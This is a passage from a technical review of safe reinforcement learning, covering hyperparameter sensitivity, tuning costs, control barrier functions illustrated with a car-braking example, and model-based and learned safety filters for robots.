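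$$\Phi(\omega) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}} \max_{h}\,\Gamma(\omega,e,h) \;-\; \max_{h}\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\Gamma(\omega,e,h)$$

where Γ is the rescaled score on task e with settings h, and 𝓔 is the set of tasks. The left-hand term is the average score when every task gets its own best settings. The right-hand term is the average score of the best single configuration for all tasks. Suppose configuration A scores 1.0 on one task and 0.2 on another, while B scores 0.7 and 0.8. Tuning each task separately gives an average of 0.9, the best single configuration (B) gives 0.75, and the sensitivity is 0.15.

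Adkins and colleagues applied the measure to PPO and six variants that normalise its inputs or learning signals, which engineers often do in the hope of making PPO easier to tune. They tried 625 combinations of four settings on five simulated robots, running each algorithm 200 times per combination on each robot, for a total of more than 4.3 million runs. No variant both raised performance and lowered sensitivity to the settings. Normalising the advantages, which is common in PPO code, raised performance but also sensitivity, so part of its benefit appears only after someone has tuned the settings for the task.

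The measure is based only on return. To use it for safe RL, someone would have to decide how to score a policy that earns a high return but breaks the limit.

Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, varied settings one at a time for three algorithms. The worst value of a setting performed within a standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases. Even PPO's clipping range, which people rarely tune, could determine whether the simulated Ant succeeded. On each task, one or two settings usually had much more effect than the others, but which ones differed between tasks. Performance tended to change smoothly as a setting changed, and settings rarely interacted in complicated ways, so an automatic search has a reasonable chance of finding good values.

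Eimer and colleagues also found that a search can choose settings that work well only on the seeds used for tuning. On Acrobot, where a two-link arm has to swing upward, an evolutionary search tuned PPO on one seed and scored 71 (lower is better). The same settings averaged 341 on ten new seeds. They therefore recommend tuning on one set of seeds and reporting results on another. Tuning on more seeds helped in some cases, but using more than three generally made the search harder and the test results worse.

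In the largest recent study, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) tuned ten algorithms that learn from fixed recordings instead of trial and error, using up to 114 datasets. In 92 per cent of the combinations of algorithm and dataset, results varied more between configurations than between random seeds. Among the best quarter of configurations, the seed mattered about as much as the settings. Running more seeds therefore can't make up for a poor search for settings, but further tuning matters less once the settings are good.

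The results also depend on the choice of tasks. When Omi and colleagues drew random subsets of ten datasets, an algorithm other than the overall winner came first about a quarter of the time. Studies of safe RL often use about ten tasks or fewer.

### Is one default configuration good enough?

Many practitioners use a library's default settings without tuning them. Omi and colleagues provide the best evidence that a single well-chosen configuration can give much of the benefit of tuning. For each setting, they took the median value among the top tenth of configurations on other tasks, then tested the resulting defaults on 25 environments they had not used to choose them. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 matches the policy that produced the data, the library's own defaults scored 0.47, the new defaults 0.70 and full tuning 0.93. The new defaults therefore gave half the benefit of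 full tuning without any trials on the new task.

None of those experiments had a cost limit. For safe RL, the strongest evidence for using default settings comes from Spoor and colleagues' own results. Dual ascent used the same starting weight and step size on all eight tasks. It met more limits than the weights chosen from 250 runs per task, and it exceeded the other four by no more than 11 per cent. However, the step size of 0.035 is SafePO's default for the same family of benchmarks, so earlier tuning on similar tasks may explain some of its success.

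Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, kept even the penalty fixed. They used a penalty factor of 5 and a threshold of 0.1 on predicted future cost for six tasks, including a drone following a circular path, a robot arm pushing a cube and a car in traffic. They report that both values worked well on all of them.

A default penalty is more plausible here because the goal is a policy with no violations at all, so the penalty only has to exceed a threshold. The method also corrects each action with up to 20 small steps that lower its predicted cost, so it doesn't rely on the penalty alone to prevent violations. But whether a factor of 5 is suitable still depends on the scale of the rewards.

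Sensitivity to the settings also depends on the task. *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (2026) found that balancing an inverted pendulum worked over most of the ranges tested for the learning rate and discount factor, while HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, was highly sensitive to both. Default settings that are robust on a simple task may therefore not be robust on a harder one.

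Claims of robustness often cover only some of a method's settings. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) describes its algorithm as effective and stable "even without careful tuning", but this claim covers only the three settings that the method introduces, not the cost limit or the usual learning rates.

A default setting is a sensible starting point, and for dual ascent with rescaled gradients it is often enough to bring the average cost close to the limit. It gives less support for concluding that a particular policy stays within the limit, or that one algorithm is better than another.

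### What tuning costs

Testing every combination of three values for each of seven settings takes 2,187 training runs, even with one seed each. Better search methods need far fewer. For Procgen, a set of video games, the published settings had taken 810 runs to find. Eimer and colleagues compared them with automatic searches of 16 and 64 runs, and an evolutionary search ranked ahead of the published settings at both sizes. Omi and colleagues recommend 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise, but warn that the ranking of algorithms can still change after that.

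Spoor and colleagues needed 23 core-hours per run. At that rate, 50 trials with one seed each would take 1,150 core-hours, or about three days on a 16-core computer, and three seeds per trial would take about nine days. Many laboratories can do that for a single task, but few can repeat it for every algorithm in a comparison, so researchers have an incentive to tune their own method and leave the rival methods at their defaults.

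Some search methods save time by stopping unpromising runs early. Eimer and colleagues found that good configurations tend to learn quickly, which supports this approach. But in the experiments in *SoK* (2026), a review of deep RL for cybersecurity, changing only PPO's learning rate or discount factor from the default drastically altered performance. Runs with either change were still improving after 2.5 million steps, by which point the default had levelled off, so a search that stopped early would have misjudged them.

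Early stopping is even riskier with an automatic penalty weight, λ. If λ takes most of the run to reach its proper level, as it may have done under PID control on the goal task, the cost early in training is a poor predictor of the final cost.

On a physical robot, the time and damage involved in tuning are bigger problems than computing time. A run of 35 million steps would keep the robot moving for eight days, so 25 trials would take more than six months. Even if the robot kept its average cost at exactly 10 per 1,000-step episode from the start, one run would add up to 350,000 units of cost, and 25 trials to nearly nine million. If each unit stands for a brush with an obstacle, the robot would break before the search was finished.

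Searching for good settings also requires trying bad ones to rule them out. If an engineer tested the crossing robot with the 25 weights that Spoor and colleagues used, 22 would be too small because they are below 6. Testing the 22 resulting policies on 1,000 crossings each would cause about 2,200 falls, in addition to those during training.

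## Does a system model remove the need for tuning?

With a system model, an engineer can calculate what a bad setting would do instead of training with it and counting the failures. A safety filter can also use the model to check each action in advance. But someone still has to choose or measure the parameters of both the filter and the model.

### A braking filter, step by step

A car approaches an obstacle while a policy controls its speed. If the brakes can slow the car by b metres per second every second, it needs v²/(2b) metres to stop from speed v. One suitable barrier function is the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop:

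$$h = D - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

D is the distance to the obstacle. While h is positive, the car can still stop in time. When h is zero, it has to brake with full force, and when h is negative, it can no longer stop in time.

The filter also limits how fast h may fall. Dzhumageldyev, Airaldi and Dabiri (2025), in *Safe model-based Reinforcement Learning via Model Predictive Control and Control Barrier Functions*, give the common form of this condition:

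$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\varphi)\,h(s_t)$$

Here φ, a number between 0 and 1, is the largest share of h that the car may lose in one step. If h starts at or above zero, losing such a share can't make it negative, so the car stays safe as long as some available action satisfies the condition.

At every step, the filter uses the system model f to predict the next state and solves a small optimisation problem:

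$$\min_{a}\;(a-a_{\text{policy}})^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad h\big(f(s_t,a)\big)\ge(1-\varphi)\,h(s_t)$$

The engine and brakes must also be able to deliver the action a. If the policy's own action satisfies the condition, it is the solution, and the filter leaves it unchanged.

Suppose the car is 15 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, the assumed braking is 5 m/s², and the filter acts ten times a second. Stopping takes 10 m, so h = 5. The policy's action would hold the speed, bringing the car to 14 m and h to 4. With φ = 0.1, h may fall only to 4.5, so the filter substitutes the gentlest braking that meets this limit, about 2.5 m/s². With φ = 0.5, h may fall to 2.5, so the car can hold its speed. With φ = 1, the filter does nothing until the car is 10 m from the obstacle, then brakes with full force.

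### One wrong number

On a wet road, the brakes might slow the car at only 3 m/s². A car that starts braking 10 m from the obstacle then hits it at √(100 − 2 × 3 × 10), or about 6.3 m/s. The table shows what happens for other values of φ if the filter still assumes 5 m/s² and the policy always tries to keep the car's speed constant.

| φ | Braking starts at | Result with true braking of 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
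| 1 | 10 m | Hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s |
| 0.5 | 12 m | Hits it at 5.9 m/s |
| 0.1 | 20 m | Hits it at 2.7 m/s |
| 0.05 | 30 m | Does not hit it |

A small φ can therefore hide an error in b. At φ = 0.05, the filter starts braking so early that it never needs more than 3 m/s². An engineer who found this value by trial and error would have a safe car, but it would slow down 30 m before every obstacle, and the engineer would not know that the brakes were weaker than assumed.

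At the other settings, the error keeps the car from stopping in time, but it comes from one number that an engineer can measure. A single hard stop on an empty road would take 16.7 m instead of the expected 10 m. With b = 3 in the formula, the filter with φ = 1 starts braking at 16.7 m and the car stops in time, without any training. Adapting a failure penalty to the weaker brakes would require retraining the policy.

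However, the model uses b to predict the effect of the brakes, and the barrier also uses it to calculate the stopping distance. If the engineer corrects only the model, the filter will still let the car come within 10 m at full speed, at which point no available action satisfies the condition.

An effect that the model leaves out is harder to find than a wrong parameter. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the car travels another 2 m before it slows down. Even with the correct b of 5, it hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s.

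### What a perfect model leaves open

Model predictive control (MPC) also depends on hand-chosen numbers. Suppose its model of the car is exact, but it plans only one second ahead and its only safety rule is to avoid the obstacle during that second. Starting at 10 m/s, the car travels 7.5 m in one second of full braking. At any greater distance, a safe one-second plan exists, so a controller designed to favor speed keeps the car at 10 m/s until it is 7.5 m away. Even with full braking from there, the car hits the obstacle at 5 m/s, nearly as fast as the car whose filter had the wrong braking strength.

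A two-second horizon would prevent the crash, and an engineer can calculate it from the model as v/b. But a longer horizon requires more computation at every step, which is a reason to keep it short. Another remedy is to add the barrier condition to MPC. Because h already includes the stopping distance, even a one-step prediction is then enough for safety.

Dzhumageldyev and colleagues say that choosing the MPC settings and the function that limits how much h can fall is difficult and depends on the problem. Poor choices can make the controller perform badly or leave it with no permitted action, so they use RL to tune some of these quantities. The MPC controller replaces the neural network, and the program adjusts the controller's parameters after comparing predicted costs with the actual costs.

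In the first experiment, an object with directly controlled acceleration has to reach a target behind a round obstacle. The controller had a horizon of only one step, by design. Before training, the object moved straight to the obstacle and slid along its edge, which was safe but slow. Training cut the total cost from 21,712 to 7,156 when the controller learned reference values for φ, and from 21,892 to 6,627 when a neural network chose φ from the state. In the first version, the settings for φ hardly changed, so most of the improvement must have come from the other learned numbers, which weight the object's final position and velocity.

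The controller's model matched the simulated object exactly, so none of this improvement came from better knowledge of the dynamics. The baseline was an untrained controller that planned only one step ahead, and a longer horizon alone might have produced much of the gain.

Several values were also set by hand. To keep the problem solvable, the controller may violate the barrier condition for a penalty. This penalty was 20⁶ (64 million) in the first experiment and 20⁷ (1.28 billion) in the second, which had two moving obstacles. A related penalty in the training signal rose from 1,000 to 100,000, and the horizon rose from one step to six. Both experiments used the same dynamics, so changing the task was enough to require new hand-set values.

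### Fitting a model to data

Often there is no accurate model to start with, and the program has to learn one. Thomas and colleagues, whose penalty bound appeared earlier, trained a group of neural networks on all the transitions recorded so far. Each network receives a state and an action and outputs a mean and a variance for the next state and reward. Training adjusts its weights to make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible:

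$$L(\theta_i) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')}\big[\log \hat T_{\theta_i}(s', r\mid s,a)\big]$$

The networks start from different random weights and process the data in a different order, so they tend to disagree where data are scarce. Their disagreement is a rough measure of the model's uncertainty, but it doesn't reveal errors that all the networks share. If every recorded drive involved gentle braking on a dry road, the networks might all agree on a stopping distance that is wrong for a wet road.

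The program then uses the networks to generate short sequences that start from recorded states, with a randomly chosen network making each prediction. The policy learns from a mix of 10 per cent real and 90 per cent generated data. A crash in a generated sequence damages nothing, which is the main safety advantage over a model-free method.

Imagined sequences have to be short because prediction errors compound. Each predicted state is the input for the next prediction, and it may lie outside the range of the training data. If every prediction adds an error of 1 mm and existing errors grow by 10 per cent per step, the total error is 16 mm after 10 steps but 138 m after 100. But the sequences that Thomas and colleagues use have to be longer than H\*, the time to an inevitable failure. For a system that fails slowly, there may be no length that meets both requirements.

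Their theory also assumes that the true next state is always in the predicted set, and that the program plans for the worst state in that set. In the experiments, the program used the average prediction instead, which worked better, probably because planning for the worst state was too cautious and hindered exploration. The safety theorem therefore doesn't apply to the algorithm they tested.

### One configuration for four robots

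Thomas and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots: Hopper, Cheetah, Ant and Humanoid. A violation occurred when a robot fell over or, for Cheetah, when its head touched the ground. Over five seeds, the method achieved similar or better returns than four model-free safe RL algorithms, with a fraction of their violations. Without the failure penalty, the same model-based algorithm learned about as quickly but had more violations. The model was therefore not enough to make the policy safe without a penalty for predicted failures.

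The model-based method used a discount factor of 0.99 and a horizon of 10 steps for all four robots, after a comparison with a horizon of 5. The program calculated the penalty from the penalty bound and the range of rewards it had observed. The model-free methods needed different settings for different robots. For the one the paper calls Lagrangian relaxation, the best value found in a search over 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 was 1,000 for Hopper and Cheetah and 1 for Ant and Humanoid.

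This is direct evidence that a model-based method can work with less tuning, but it has two weaknesses. All four chosen values lie at an end of the search range, so better ones may lie outside it and the baseline may have been poorly tuned. Also, the penalty formula uses the rewards, discount factor and horizon, but not the model's predictions. A model-free program could use the same formula, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the reduction in tuning would remain if it did.

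The same question arises on a larger scale with agents that use a *world model*, a learned model that predicts in a compressed internal representation instead of in raw observations. The best-known example is DreamerV3. In *Nature* in 2025, Danijar Hafner and colleagues reported that it outperformed specialised methods on more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to Minecraft, with a single configuration. They attribute this consistency across tasks to techniques that normalise and rescale the learning signals, but those techniques don't require a model. They may still work better with one, since Adkins and colleagues had mixed results with such techniques in PPO.

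DreamerV3 also has no cost limit to meet. SafeDreamer extends it to safe RL with a Lagrange multiplier, which brings back the multiplier's settings. DreamerV3's results therefore show that an agent with a learned model can do without tuning for each task when the only goal is a high return, but they don't show whether the same is true under a safety constraint.

### Learned dynamics with learned barriers

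Two methods from 2026 learn both the dynamics and the boundary of the safe region. In *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) present one of them, PECTS. It models the dynamics with a group of networks much like that of Thomas and colleagues, and trains a barrier network on nearby states that a sensor labels safe or unsafe. At each step, PECTS samples many action sequences and simulates them in the learned model. If a sequence breaks the barrier condition, PECTS replaces its opening actions with safe ones from another sequence. It then carries out the first action of the best sequence.

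The experiments compared PECTS with several other methods on three simulated robots, each of which had to follow a circle and reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The table gives the percentage of test episodes without a violation across five trained policies, each tested for 200 episodes. PETS+SC is a model-based method that uses a learned safety classifier instead of a barrier. The point mass is a robot whose acceleration is controlled directly.

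| Task | PECTS | PETS+SC | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, circle | 100 | 100 | 97.9 | 94.7 |
| Unicycle, goal | 100 | 100 | 94.5 | 99.7 |
| Car, circle | 100 | 89.5 | 94 | 100 |
| Car, goal | 100 | 100 | 84.8 | 99.5 |
| Point mass, circle | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 |
| Point mass, goal | 100 | 100 | 86.4 | 98.4 |

The model-based methods trained for 500 episodes and the model-free ones for 5,000. Even so, the car reached its goal in 98 per cent of episodes with PECTS, compared with 3.4 per cent with PPO-Lagrangian and 0.3 per cent with CPO. When following the circle, however, PECTS earned less reward than PPO-Lagrangian on all three robots, and on the point mass PPO-Lagrangian also committed no violations.

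PECTS used the same φ (0.05) and the same cap on the barrier's steepness for all six tasks. Its horizon was 25 steps for two robots and 40 for the car. Kaypak and colleagues also set the weights for the parts of the barrier's training objective by hand, choosing them to favour safety.

The sensor also encodes some knowledge of the dynamics. For the point mass, it enlarges the robot's outline in proportion to the square of the robot's speed toward an obstacle, the same v² that appears in the braking filter. The right constant of proportionality depends on how hard the robot can brake. Kaypak and colleagues acknowledge that relying on such complex sensors is a limitation.

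They also calculate how much model error the barrier can tolerate. The condition holds for the real system if the margin by which it holds in the model is at least

$$L_h\,(\varepsilon_\mu + \varepsilon_q)$$

where L_h is the cap on the barrier's steepness, ε_μ is the error in the predicted mean and ε_q is the amount by which the model underestimates the spread. A steeper barrier therefore magnifies the same prediction error. Training encourages a margin but can't ensure that it is large enough, because the two errors are differences from the unknown true dynamics.

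Even with the true noise distribution, the guarantee covers only short periods. In an example 1,000-step episode with the car, an earlier bound on the probability of leaving the safe set stayed close to 1, too high to guarantee safety. A new bound was near zero when computed over the next 25 steps (half a second), but when computed over 40 or 50 steps, it rose when the car came close to a wall.

In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) deal with model error by keeping the system away from states where the model is unreliable. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, trains a safety filter entirely in a learned model. The filter receives a reward of 1 for every step in which the system is safe and the networks' disagreement stays below a threshold. If either condition fails, it receives a large penalty and the simulated episode ends. The control policy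 then collects real data with this filter in place. The new data enlarge the region in which the model is reliable, so the next filter can be less restrictive.

They tested the method with ten seeds on a cart-pole that has to reach a goal and on Walker, a simulated two-legged robot with 17 state variables. It reduced failures during training by at least a factor of 100 compared with PPO-Lagrangian and two other methods, and failed at most once per run on the cart-pole. Its return was the highest of the safe methods on the cart-pole and similar to PPO-Lagrangian's on Walker. A model-based method without safety measures had a higher return on both.

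The method needs initial real data, and on a physical machine someone would have to collect it safely by other means. On Walker, performance then stagnated, and Eisele and colleagues suggest that the method has difficulty enlarging the reliable region when there are many state variables. The method also adds new settings, including the disagreement threshold, the mixture of starting states for imagined episodes and a weight that discourages the filter from forbidding too much. When they removed this weight on the cart-pole, the filter still prevented failures but the return dropped.

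So learned models can greatly reduce the number of failures, and some of their settings carry over between tasks. But choosing the disagreement threshold is much like choosing φ for the braking filter. A strict threshold protects against errors in the model but also rules out safe actions that would have earned more reward.

### A model-free learner behind a filter

The model doesn't have to choose the actions. A model-free algorithm can learn the task while a model-based filter corrects its mistakes. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, describe theirs as the first algorithm to combine model-free RL with control barrier functions in this way. Their model has a known part and an unknown remainder:

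$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t) + g(s_t)\,a_t + d(s_t)$$

The functions f and g come from a rough physical model, and a Gaussian process learns the remainder d from data. The filter subtracts a multiple of the remaining uncertainty from the predicted barrier value, so it is more cautious where it has little data. A multiple of 2 corresponds to 95 per cent confidence. If no action satisfies the condition, the filter may break it, but incurs a penalty with a weight such as 10¹². Cheng and colleagues report that the exact weight hardly matters as long as it is very large. A failure penalty in RL can't be chosen this freely, because the policy has to learn from it, whereas the filter solves a new optimisation problem at every step.

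In one test, a simulated pendulum had to stay within one radian of vertical. The rough model overstated the pendulum's mass and length by 40 per cent. TRPO and DDPG, two model-free algorithms, left the safe region many times while they learned. The filtered versions never left it and learned faster. In a second test, the program controlled the fourth car in a line of five. Almost all runs without the filter had collisions, but no run with it did. DDPG failed to learn a good policy for this task even with the filter, but it stayed safe, so safety didn't depend on successful learning.

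The safe learner may have succeeded partly because the model underestimated the motor. The torque's effect on the pendulum is proportional to 1/(ml²), so the model's errors made the motor seem 2.7 times weaker than it was. The opposite error is more dangerous, as when real brakes are weaker than the model predicts. The correction d depends only on the state, so it can't fully represent an error in the effect of an action.

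In *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticise this assumption in earlier work because it can bias the learned model and invalidate the safety guarantee. They learn a correction that includes the action. They also warn that fast approximations of a Gaussian process usually underestimate the uncertainty, so they add a margin based on past mistakes. After each step, the program compares the predicted barrier value with the actual one. To allow a 5 per cent chance of error, it sets the margin to cover about 95 per cent of past mistakes, and updates it as new data arrive.

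The margin can reflect only errors that have already occurred. In the wet-road example, the model predicts the car's motion perfectly until the car needs more than 3 m/s² of braking, so the recorded errors and the margin are all zero before the first emergency. An engineer would still have to test the brakes, or let the program test them somewhere safe.

A filter might also prevent the policy from learning the best safe behaviour. Cheng and colleagues argued that a learner should account for the filter's corrections, since otherwise it keeps improving a policy that never runs. They therefore trained a second network to reproduce past corrections and added its output to the policy's action.

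*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh et al., 2025) proves that the learner can ignore the filter without losing anything in the long run. The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. A *perfect* filter leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one. The policy can therefore produce any safe behaviour and no unsafe behaviour, so the best policy in the filtered environment earns exactly as much as the best safe policy. Any algorithm that would converge in an ordinary environment also converges in the filtered one, and the safety constraint needs no penalty or multiplier.

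The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded, that the dynamics don't change over time and that every episode starts in a state from which safety is possible. It also assumes a perfect filter, which is harder to meet because it requires knowing the largest region in which the system can stay safe forever. The braking filter is perfect only with the correct b and φ = 1. With φ = 0.1, it intervenes 20 m from the obstacle, although the car could safely hold its speed for another 10 m. The policy may then converge to the best behaviour that this filter permits, which can be slower than necessary. The theorem also doesn't cover how long learning takes, which was part of Cheng and colleagues' concern.

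The filter has to stay in place after training. A policy trained with the braking filter may propose full speed toward every obstacle, because the filter always stopped the car and no crash occurred during training.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated two-wheeled car with two tasks and five seeds. Both of their filters used a fallback policy trained in the simulator. The first filter simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and permits the action only if the car comes to a safe stop. It had no violations during training, and its returns matched or exceeded those of CPO and ordinary soft actor-critic. However, it makes its predictions with the simulator, so it has an exact system model. The second filter uses a neural network to judge whether the current state is safe, without simulation. It had fewer violations than the two unfiltered methods but did not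 eliminate them.

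## Can safety certificates be learned without a model?

The braking filter needs a model only to predict the next state. Its condition compares the barrier value h in the current state with the value in the next state, and a log of past drives contains both states. A program can therefore check whether a recorded step met the condition without a model of the brakes. Several research groups have used this idea to learn a barrier function, or a whole filter, from experience. They call their methods model-free but mean different things by it.

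### Learning a barrier from recorded transitions

In 2023, Yang, Jiang and colleagues, in *Model-Free Safe Reinforcement Learning through Neural Barrier Certificate*, trained a barrier network on transitions that the policy had collected. Training reduces the network's violations of the properties that make a function a barrier. A typical loss for this purpose is

$$L = \underset{\text{unsafe } s}{\text{mean}}\,\max(0,\,m+h(s)) \;+\; w_1\,\underset{\text{start } s}{\text{mean}}\,\max(0,\,m-h(s)) \;+\; w_2\,\underset{h(s)\ge 0}{\text{mean}}\,\max\big(0,\,(1-\varphi)h(s)-h(s')\big)$$

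where s′ is the state that followed s, m is a safety margin, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. The loss pushes h below zero in unsafe states and above zero in the states where episodes start. It also penalises any recorded step in which h fell by more than the permitted share φ. Without the term for starting states, a network could reach zero loss by treating every state as unsafe.

The last term carries information about a crash back to earlier states. If h is negative at the moment of the crash, the state one step earlier can satisfy the condition only if its h is negative too, and so on. For a car that was doomed 25 steps before it crashed, this chain has 25 links. Yang and colleagues therefore extend the condition to several steps at once. With φ = 0.1 and ten steps, it requires

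$$h(s_{t+10}) \ge 0.9^{10}\,h(s_t) \approx 0.35\,h(s_t)$$

so the information can travel back ten steps at a time. A longer window relies less on the network's own, possibly wrong, values, but it depends more on which actions the policy happened to take. The number of steps therefore trades bias against variance.

The policy then has to satisfy the same condition. The recorded steps came from the old policy, so the program weights each step by how much more or less likely the new policy is to take the same action, much as PPO does.

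This method is model-free in the strictest sense, since it needs neither equations nor predictions of the next state. Yang and colleagues tested it on classic control tasks, robot collision avoidance and simulated driving, and report "near-zero constraint violations", though they measured this result rather than proving it. The program also learns the boundary of the safe region from runs that crossed it, so training on a physical car would involve some crashes.

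### Querying a simulator at every step

Zhao, He and Liu, in *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning* (2021), kept the filter but replaced the equations with a simulator. Their implicit safe set algorithm uses a *safety index*, which works like a barrier function with the sign reversed, so that positive values mean danger. For a robot avoiding an obstacle, the index is

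$$I = \sigma + d_{\min}^{\,n} - d^{\,n} - k\,\dot d$$

where d is the distance to the obstacle, d_min the smallest distance allowed and ḋ the rate at which the distance grows. When the robot approaches, ḋ is negative and the index rises. The designer chooses σ, n and k.

The policy proposes an action, and the program simulates one step to see what the index would become. If the index would be too high, the program searches for a replacement:

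- Starting from the proposed action, it moves outward in several random directions, doubling its step until the simulator shows that an action is safe.
- In each direction, it narrows down the boundary between safe and unsafe actions by repeated halving.
- It then applies the boundary action closest to the proposal.
- If no direction leads to a safe action, it tests a grid of actions, making the grid finer until it finds one.

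Each test is a call to the simulator, so a search in ten directions with ten tests in each would simulate 100 steps for every step the robot takes. In the experiments, simulation took up 98 per cent of the algorithm's computing time. A real robot can't try an action and take it back, so the method needs something that predicts the next state for any action. Zhao and colleagues suggest a detailed simulator or a neural network trained on data. Either one is a system model in the sense used so far, even if nobody can write it as a short equation.

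The safety index also depends on the dynamics. With n = 1, the design rule is

$$k \ge \frac{v_{\max}}{b}$$

where v_max is the top speed and b the maximum braking. For a car with a top speed of 10 m/s and brakes that deliver 5 m/s², k must be at least 2 seconds, which is exactly the time the car needs to stop. With σ and d_min set to zero, the filter starts braking 20 m from the obstacle, twice the distance an emergency stop would take. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 3 m/s², but the simulator still assumes 5. The 2021 version of the rule only stops the index from rising further, so the filter eases off the brakes as the car slows, and the car hits the obstacle at about 1.3 m/s.

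Under certain assumptions, the algorithm provably keeps a robot in the safe set if it starts there. The 2021 proof assumes that the time between decisions is almost zero. The journal version, *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2025, allows a longer interval and adds a proof that a robot that starts outside the set returns to it in finite time. This version requires σ to exceed the largest distance the robot can close in one step, which is 1 m for a car travelling at 10 m/s and making ten decisions a second.

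Both proofs assume round robots and obstacles on a flat surface, deterministic dynamics and an accurate simulator. They also assume that the robot can combine any permitted acceleration with any permitted turning rate, and that only one obstacle is critical at a time. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls these assumptions easy to meet in practice. That seems optimistic for a car, whose tyres can't brake and turn at full strength at once, or for a robot in a narrow corridor, where both walls can be critical at the same time.

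In the 2021 experiments on OpenAI's Safety Gym, PPO with this filter had no violations on any task, including one with a four-legged robot that has 12 motor commands. It earned 95 per cent of the reward of established safe RL methods, with a standard deviation of 9 points. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO did not reach zero violations even with a cost limit of 0. But only the filter could query the simulator before each action, and the same simulator determined the outcome, so the comparison shows the benefit of having an exact model more than the benefit of doing without one.

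### Learning the filter's constraints

A conventional predictive safety filter plans several actions ahead, checks that the plan stays safe, and keeps its first action as close as possible to the policy's proposal. For a system with linear dynamics, x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k, this is a *quadratic program*, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints:

$$\min_y\;\tfrac12\,y^\top P y + q^\top y \quad\text{subject to}\quad Hy + Wx + w \ge 0$$

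Here y is the list of planned actions and x is the current state. P and q express the aim of staying close to the proposal. Normally an engineer calculates H, W and w from the model's A and B. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) let PPO learn them instead. They treat ten iterations of a standard solver as the layers of a neural network, so training can adjust the constraints according to how well the filter performs. For the cart-pole, with four planned values and 30 constraints, there are 270 numbers to learn.

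The experiments added noise to a conventional controller's commands to make them unsafe. The table shows the percentage of cart-pole time steps with a violation, over 100 episodes per test.

| Task and mean noise | No filter | Model-based filter | Ordinary network | Learned quadratic program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance, 5 | 78.7 | 0 | 7.4 | 0 |
| Balance, 8 | 85.3 | No solution | 9.6 | 0 |
| Follow a path, 5 | 23.3 | 68.1 | 0 | 0 |
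| Follow a path, 8 | 97.3 | No solution | 0.7 | 0 |

The learned filter also needs about 36 times less computation per step than the model-based one. Yin and colleagues attribute its advantage to training over whole episodes, whereas the conventional filter looks only a few steps ahead and can steer the system into a state from which the filter can't recover it.

However, the model-based filter was a weak baseline. In one test it caused nearly three times as many violations as having no filter. It used a linear approximation of the cart-pole, while the simulation was nonlinear. It also reached states where it had no solution on a much simpler system with linear dynamics. With an exact model and a well-chosen final safe set for its plans, a predictive filter that starts with a solution always has one at the next step, so the baseline was probably not set up properly.

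Training needs only ordinary experience, as does running the filter, but checking the safety certificate requires knowing A and B. The certificate requires that for every state x in the safe set, and for every action the policy might propose, the next state Ax + Bu is also in the set. A verifier checks this by searching for the worst possible violation. The exact search is hard, so Yin and colleagues propose an easier, relaxed problem that bounds the worst case. If this bound shows no violation, the filter is safe.

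An engineer without a model can therefore train this filter but can't certify it. The certificate also assumes the solver runs until it finds the exact optimum, but the learned filter normally stops after ten iterations. The certificate covers only linear systems, so it doesn't directly apply to the nonlinear cart-pole in the table.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via a Model-Free Safety Certifier* (2024) uses "model-free" in yet another sense. Its program computes a safety certifier directly from data, without the usual step of first fitting a model.

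### Between the samples

A barrier condition protects a system only if it holds in every state the system can reach, but a learned barrier satisfies the condition, at best, in the states that appear in the data.

Averaging can hide violations even there. If the condition fails by 1 in one state and holds with a margin of 1 in another, the average is zero and looks acceptable. The loss above avoids this by counting only the violations, but it cannot detect violations in states that were never visited.

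One remedy is to require a margin at every tested state, large enough to cover its surroundings. Take the braking filter with φ = 0.1 and a car that holds its speed. The condition holds with a margin of

$$0.1\,\Big(D - \frac{v^2}{2b} - v\Big)$$

At speeds up to 10 m/s and with b = 5, this margin changes by at most 0.1 per metre of distance and 0.3 per m/s of speed. If an engineer tests every whole metre and every whole m/s, every state is within 0.5 m and 0.5 m/s of a tested one. A margin of 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.2 at every tested state is therefore enough to cover the states in between. With b = 3, the required margin rises to about 0.27, so calculating it requires knowledge of the brakes. For a walking robot, this calculation may be impossible because the forces jump when a foot touches the ground. A grid of test points is also impractical for systems with many state variables.

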